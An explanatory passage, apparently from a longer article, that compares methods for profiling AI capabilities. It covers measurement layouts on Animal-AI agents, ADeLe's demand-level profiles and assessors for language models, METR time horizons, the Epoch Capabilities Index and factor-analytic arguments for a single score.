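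Team B described about 75% of the agents correctly. It did especially well with agents that had object permanence and one specific weakness, such as trouble with lava, which the agents have to avoid. But it failed to spot two "fraudsters", which went to where they had last seen the reward. This strategy works on most of the tasks but fails when a reward changes direction while the lights are out, a situation adapted from an experiment with day-old chicks. Only 36 of the 586 tasks that required object permanence were of this kind, so the fraudsters' failures there had little effect on the estimate.

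Errors were generally larger when Team B's layout lacked a feature that mattered. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical (root-mean-square) error for object permanence was 0.28 across all 30 agents, but 0.13 for the 13 agents whose designs used only features in the layout. For crossing ramps, the error was 0.38 across all agents and 0.27 for those 13. This was true for five of the seven capabilities. For vision, the error was higher among the 13 agents (0.24, compared with 0.16 across all agents), and for memory it was about the same.

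For one agent, a missing feature misled Team B. Team A had given the agent object permanence only in tasks where a reward disappears at one of three places, as in a game with cups. Team B's layout did not include the type of task, so the team concluded that the agent lacked object permanence and had trouble with platforms. This was reasonable, because the cup tasks were the only object-permanence tasks without platforms. The test was fairly favourable to the method, since both teams knew the tasks well and belonged to the same research group. Real agents may have weaknesses that nobody on either team would think of.

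### Capability estimates in ADeLe

Writing a layout takes detailed knowledge of the task, and ADeLe has to cover questions on subjects from chemistry to law. ADeLe also has too many dimensions for a complete grid, since 18 demands with six levels each allow about 100 trillion combinations. Zhou and colleagues instead draw a separate characteristic curve for each dimension.

To keep other demands from distorting a curve, they use only instances in which no other demand has a higher level than the chosen one. A question with level 4 for natural-science knowledge and level 3 for logical reasoning stays in the natural-science curve. If its reasoning level were 5, they would leave it out, because a failure could easily be due to the reasoning. Using only instances with a single demand above zero would have discarded most of the collection.

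They then calculate the model's success rate at each level and fit a falling logistic curve to these points. All levels count equally, apart from those with fewer than 100 instances, which count less. They also add an artificial point with zero success at level 20 and give it half of the total weight. The model's capability, which they call "ability", is the level at which the curve falls to a 50% chance of success.

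Strictly speaking, they calculate the area under the curve from level 0 upwards. If θ is the level with 50% success and a is the steepness, the area is ln(1 + exp(aθ)) / a. This is almost the same as θ when the curve begins near 100%, but not when the curve is flat. With θ = 2 and a = 0.5, for example, the area is about 2.6. An advantage of using the area is that it can't be negative, even for a model that fails most of the easiest questions.

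Natural-science knowledge was the dominant demand in about 3,800 of the 16,108 instances. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, answered 62% of these correctly, and its capability on this dimension was 4.3. In the preprint, Zhou and colleagues point out that repeating the 699 instances at level 5 another 500 times would lower the overall success rate to below 40% but leave the capability at 4.3. In a more realistic check, they removed about 62% of the instances, mostly ones with demands very similar to those of other instances, and the profiles of all 15 models stayed nearly the same.

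The estimates still depend on which demands occur together. A question at level 5 for natural-science knowledge may also need level 5 reasoning, in which case it counts towards both curves. If most hard science questions are like this, a model that reasons badly will seem to know less science than it does. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their selection rule creates this dependence. A measurement layout can include both demands in one formula, but it also needs instances in which the two demands vary separately.

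Across the 15 models, knowledge depended mainly on size. Models trained to reason step by step were stronger at logic, mathematics, identifying relevant information and understanding other minds. The result for other minds is tentative because it relies on only about 300 instances. In both model families compared by size, the largest model was little better than the second-largest on nearly all dimensions.

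### Later profiles

Researchers have since used layouts for other kinds of systems. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) profiled entries to a contest in Melting Pot, a collection of simulated social situations for AI agents. Twenty-three teams competed, and the final round used 51 scenarios they had not seen. Some lower-scoring entries had stronger cooperation abilities than higher-scoring ones, while the top entries tended to do well where cooperation was unnecessary. The winner reportedly used fixed rules written for particular environments. Tešić and colleagues suspect that at least one leading team optimised for scenarios that did not need cooperation, which the ranking alone would not have revealed.

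*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) combines layouts with annotated demand levels to profile AI agents. It compares capability with demand using the logarithm of their ratio, whereas the 2023 layouts used the difference. It also identifies a drawback of studying one system at a time. If an agent often fails tasks that demand a lot of reasoning, it may be weak at reasoning, or the model may give reasoning too little weight in those tasks. Results from one agent cannot distinguish these explanations, but results from many agents could if the model used the same weights for all of them. So researchers can profile a system independently of others only if they fix some quantities in advance, as Burden and colleagues did with the penalty for rewards behind the agent.

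ADeLe profiles of newer models are harder to find. In May 2026 the project's website, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, still profiled only the original 15 models, all released before the March 2025 preprint. The ADeLe Team mentions that GPT-5 reasons better than standard models, but the team's published profiles cover the same 15. Newer models would also be difficult to place on the present scales. OpenAI's o1 already solved 84% of the instances, and some capabilities in the original profiles are above 5, beyond the highest level in the data. Estimates that high depend heavily on the shape of the fitted curve and on the artificial zero at level 20, so a reliable profile of a stronger model would require harder questions and rubrics with more levels.

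## Predicting new results and comparing rival measures

A capability profile should help an evaluator predict how a system will do on instances it has not attempted. In step 6 of Burnell and colleagues' procedure, the evaluator tests this by building predictive models from the features and comparing them with simpler methods, such as assuming that the system's average success rate will hold.

### The 2022 prediction test

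Burnell and colleagues used 75% of the Animal-AI results to fit their models and treated the other 25% as new cases. The feature-based model was a decision tree, built with the C5.0 program, which sorts cases by a series of questions, such as whether the reward is farther away than a certain distance. The tree's inputs also included which agent was making the attempt.

"Not a Number" reports three measures of prediction error. The error rate is the share of wrong yes-or-no predictions. Absolute error and squared error apply to predictions expressed as probabilities. If a method gives an agent an 80% chance of success and the agent fails, the absolute error is 0.8 and the squared error is 0.64.

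| Method | Error rate | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict success | 45.3% | 45.3% | 45.3% |
| Success rate of all agents together | 48.0% | 49.6% | 24.8% |
| Each agent's own success rate | 33.6% | 34.9% | 17.6% |
| Decision tree with all features | 19.7% | 29.3% | 14.8% |
| Decision tree with the three relevant features | 20.6% | 30.2% | 15.4% |

The trees make about 40% fewer errors than predictions based on each agent's own success rate, but judging by the numbers in the table, this comparison seems to overstate the trees' advantage.

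All agents together succeeded in 54.7% of the new cases. A forecaster who knew only this rate and had to answer yes or no should always say yes, and would be wrong 45.3% of the time. The error rate in the table is 48.0%, which fits a forecaster who answers at random and says yes 54.7% of the time. That forecaster's expected error rate is 2 × 0.547 × 0.453 = 49.6%, and with about 1,700 predictions, chance could easily explain the gap. The error rate for each agent's own average (33.6%) is also close to its mean absolute error (34.9%), as it would be if the answers were random. For the trees, the error rate is far below the mean absolute error, which suggests that they always answered yes when success was more likely than failure. The paper's only comment is that models "may behave stochastically", so this explanation is an inference from the numbers.

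The averages would have looked much better if they had been converted into firm predictions of success or failure. The 2023 paper on measurement layouts lists every agent's success rate on 69 of the tasks. Predicting success for each agent that passes more than half of those tasks, and failure for every other agent, would give an error rate of about 22%. The error rate for all 99 tasks is probably a little higher, but the trees' advantage over the averages in firm predictions may be only a few percentage points.

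Mean squared error is a fairer comparison because it scores the probabilities directly. It falls from 17.6% to 14.8% with all features and to 15.4% with the three relevant ones, a relative reduction of 12 to 16%. The features improve predictions, but less than knowing which agent is making the attempt, which lowers the error from 24.8% to 17.6%.

Burnell and colleagues conclude that distance, reward size and position in front or behind capture most of what the features can predict, and the small difference between the two trees supports this. However, reward size correlated with success hardly more strongly than colour did. They don't report results with any one of the three features left out, so we can't tell from the table whether reward size improves the predictions at all.

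The test also provides little evidence about unfamiliar conditions. The new cases came from the same competition, and the paper reports no test in which the mix of instances changed, although such changes were a main reason for rejecting averages. If the researchers split the data by individual result, the tree's training data also included most of the "new" arenas, with other agents in them. In that case item response theory could have made predictions too, since it would have had a difficulty estimate for each arena. The paper does not include it among the five methods.

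### Choosing what to test next

Predictions can also show where further tests would be most informative. Many cells in y.yang's characteristic grid are empty because the competition had no instances with those characteristics. The tree predicts a success rate close to 100% for some of these cells, so Burnell and colleagues consider testing there less necessary. A test would reveal more where the prediction is borderline, such as in the cell where standardized size and distance are both −1.

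Confident predictions for empty cells still need checking. A decision tree makes the same prediction for every case in a branch, even if all the data in that branch come from one end of its range. The tree was also fitted to all 68 agents at once, so its prediction for y.yang may partly reflect how other agents behave. Testing y.yang on a few cases in the supposedly safe cells would show whether the tree is right about it.

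In step 9, the evaluator uses areas of weakness to improve the benchmark, the system or its training. For example, if an agent fails whenever the reward is behind it, its developers could add training arenas that require turning around. In step 10, the evaluator repeats the process, returning to step 2 to annotate any important feature that was missing, or to step 1 to collect more results if there are too few instances of some kind. The Animal-AI data need more instances to fill the gaps in distance and to separate the effect of distance from that of turning around.

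### Measurement layouts on held-out tasks

Burden and colleagues tested their layouts with the Brier score, the mean squared error of probability forecasts. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. For the real Animal-AI agents, they held out a random 20% of the tasks, predicted the results, and repeated this 15 times with different selections. The layouts did better than the average for agents with success rates between 20% and 70%. There is little variation to explain in the results of agents that nearly always pass or nearly always fail.

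For the 30 synthetic agents, the layout predicted results better than the agent's average success rate in 21 cases, equally well in 4 and worse in 5. The mean Brier score across all agents was about 0.13 for the layouts and 0.18 for the averages. The gains were largest for agents with one clear weakness. For example, the Brier score for an agent that usually failed when there was lava was 0.067 with the layout and 0.250 with the average. The researchers also included several agents that pass every task with the same fixed probability, for which no method can be expected to beat the average. The size of the overall gain depends partly on which weaknesses the researchers chose.

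Good predictions do not guarantee that a profile is right. Team B misread the agent that had object permanence only in cup tasks, blaming its failures on platforms. The layout still predicted this agent's results almost perfectly, with a Brier score of 0.012 compared with 0.250 for the average, because none of the cup tasks had platforms. The same explanation would give the wrong prediction for a cup task with a platform.

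Burden and colleagues also divide the Brier score into calibration and refinement. Calibration measures whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and refinement measures how well the forecasts separate likely successes from likely failures. An agent's average is almost perfectly calibrated when the new tasks resemble the old ones, but it predicts the same chance of success for every task. They argue that removing easy tasks would ruin the average's calibration but leave the layout's predictions about as good as before. This is plausible for agents whose weaknesses the layout describes correctly, but they did not test it.

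### Predicting what language models can answer

ADeLe provides a harder test because some predictions are for new tasks and benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate assessor for each of 15 language models. Each assessor is a random forest, which averages many decision trees. It takes 19 numbers for each question (the 18 demand levels and unguessability) and estimates the chance that the model will answer correctly.

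They compared it with two assessors that work from the question's text. One is a random forest that uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the words' meanings. The other is Llama 3.1 8B, a language model they fine-tuned (trained further) to predict success.

The researchers scored the predictions by AUROC, which measures how well an assessor ranks successes above failures, and by expected calibration error. To calculate calibration error, they grouped questions by predicted chance of success and averaged the gaps between each group's mean prediction and actual success rate, weighted by group size. If the assessor predicts an 80% chance of success for a group of questions and the model answers 77% of them correctly, the gap is 0.03. An evaluator needs both measures. An assessor that gives every question the model's average success rate is well calibrated on familiar questions,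 but its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance.

| Assessor | AUROC, familiar tasks | AUROC, new tasks | Calibration error, familiar tasks | Calibration error, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.011 | 0.022 |
| Text embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.032 | 0.047 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.043 | 0.075 |

These are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones. On familiar tasks, the demand levels are better calibrated than the fine-tuned model but rank questions no better. They also require much less computation once the annotations exist, with training taking 4 seconds per language model on a laptop chip, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned Llama.

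The demand levels have a clearer advantage on unfamiliar material. When Zhou and colleagues withheld entire benchmarks from training, the demand-based assessor's AUROC fell to 0.75 and its calibration error rose to 0.04, while the other two assessors got much worse. An AUROC of 0.75 means that, given one success and one failure picked at random, the assessor rates the failure as more likely to succeed about a quarter of the time. The assessor could help decide which questions a person should check, but it is too unreliable to guarantee individual answers.

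Most of the decline on new benchmarks came from the reasoning models, whose AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because the benchmarks cover different combinations of demands, so removing one can leave a gap in the training data, and because the collection has too few questions hard enough for the strongest models. They expect better coverage to make predictions on new benchmarks as good as those on familiar ones, but this remains a hypothesis. The 15 models end with OpenAI's o1, so these results don't show how well the method predicts the failures of later and stronger systems.

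GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models, with an AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, probably because its failures follow a more regular pattern. GPT-4o also annotated the demands, so its ratings might reflect which tasks GPT-4o tends to fail, but it was also the most predictable model for the two assessors that did not use those ratings.

Some failures are unpredictable in principle. According to Zhou and colleagues, models may guess correctly, give different answers to the same question, or react to small changes in wording that leave the demand levels unchanged. Mistakes in grading and annotation add noise. Even a perfect set of scales would therefore not reach an AUROC of 1.

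The developers of the scales ran these tests themselves. In the post *recent progress on the science of evaluations*, one of the paper's co-authors admits to probably being "somewhat biased" in favour of the method. PredictaBoard, a benchmark by some of the same researchers, provides a common format for comparing assessors. Tests by other groups, on new models and on questions from outside the original collection, would be stronger evidence.

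### How many dimensions do predictions need?

Zhou and colleagues also trained assessors with only six of the 19 dimensions: knowing what one knows, unguessability, knowledge of formal sciences, abstraction, logical reasoning and identifying relevant information. On average, predictive power fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. The researchers present this as an advantage because a short list is easier to annotate, but it also means that the other 13 dimensions add little to predictions on these benchmarks.

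Unguessability was the second most important of the 19 dimensions. An assessor that used only the three extraneous dimensions (atypicality, volume and unguessability) still made fairly good predictions. Part of ADeLe's success therefore comes from the form of the test questions, such as how many answers they offer. That part may not carry over to everyday use, where people rarely give a model a list of answers to choose from.

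The other dimensions can still be useful even if leaving them out makes predictions only slightly worse. When two demands rise together across a set of benchmarks, either one can replace the other in a forecast, just as platform served as a proxy for task type in the synthetic agent's results. But an evaluator has to separate them to find out why a model fails.

### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures difficulty by a single feature, the time a task takes a skilled person. In the 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, its researchers timed people on tasks that mostly involved software. For each AI model, they fitted a curve of the form

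P = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where t is the human time, β is the steepness of the curve and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

METR's time horizon comes from a characteristic curve with one demand, and it needs no results from other AI systems. It is also expressed in units of time, which people understand. METR found that the time horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. A profile with 18 dimensions cannot express such a trend as simply.

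ADeLe's volume scale measures almost the same quantity, but Zhou and colleagues treat volume as extraneous to capability. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, completes 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. It would fail most such tasks even though it has the skills each step requires. But reliability over many steps matters a lot to someone who wants to delegate a day's work.

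Human time also leaves out some causes of failure. METR's researchers rated tasks for "messiness", such as unclear feedback or a changing environment, and found that models did worse on messier tasks than task length alone would predict. Messiness is an instance feature, and it added information that the single number lacked.

### A single index from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index, developed by Epoch AI, gives each model one number based on its scores on many benchmarks. The 2025 paper *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the method, which resembles item response theory but treats a whole benchmark as one item. The expected score is

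S = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker from stronger models. A statistical procedure estimates all three from the table of scores. Two models can then be compared even if they took different tests, provided that other models link those tests. This matters because developers replace benchmarks as soon as the best systems approach full marks.

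Zhou and colleagues object to methods that depend on the population of models, because AI systems change much faster than human populations do. The index can predict a model's score on a benchmark the model has not taken, but estimating the benchmark's difficulty requires other models' scores. The index also doesn't explain why a model fails one question and passes another.

An older psychometric method, the linear logistic test model, can estimate the difficulty of an item that no system has attempted. It calculates an item's difficulty as a weighted sum of its demands,

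b = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_K d_K,

and then compares this difficulty with a single ability for each test-taker. Once researchers have estimated the weights, they can predict results on new items from the annotations alone. The weights are the same for everyone, however, so the method cannot describe one system that is weak at reasoning and another that lacks knowledge.

### Comparisons with people and expert ratings

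Burnell's later framework at Google DeepMind, published in 2026, keeps cognitive abilities separate but compares AI systems with human baselines. This makes the results easier to interpret for anyone who wants to know whether a system has reached human level. But the results depend on which people take the tests, and a percentile can be hard to interpret when people perform similarly on a task. ADeLe also refers to a human population, but only to define how demanding each level is.

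In 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) introduced its AI Capability Indicators, which use expert judgement to place current AI on five-level scales in nine areas, including language, creativity and robotics. Experts can consider evidence that no benchmark covers, and policymakers can read the result without statistical training. But the levels describe the state of the technology too broadly for an operator to predict whether a particular system will succeed on a particular instance.

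### The case for one number

The main statistical argument for a single score is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Studies of language models have found between one and three factors behind their benchmark scores, far fewer than ADeLe's 18 dimensions. If one general factor explains most of the differences between models, ranking them by a single index loses little information. The Animal-AI results also support this argument, since the capability number and the success rate ranked the 68 agents almost identically.

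The disagreement between these studies weakens any claim to have found the true number of capabilities. Zhou and colleagues also object that somebody has to interpret each factor afterwards, whereas a demand scale is defined from the start. Neither point refutes the strong correlation between models' scores, which all of these studies find to some degree. Some psychometric models combine one general factor with several narrower ones, so evidence for a general factor does not rule out specific strengths.

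Much of the disagreement arises because the two methods explain different things. Factor analysis explains why some models score higher than others, while an assessor explains why one model passes some instances and fails others. Suppose three cars always finish in the same order, whatever the weather, and all three have far more accidents in fog. One factor would perfectly describe the differences between the cars, but a passenger would also need to know that accidents are more common in fog.
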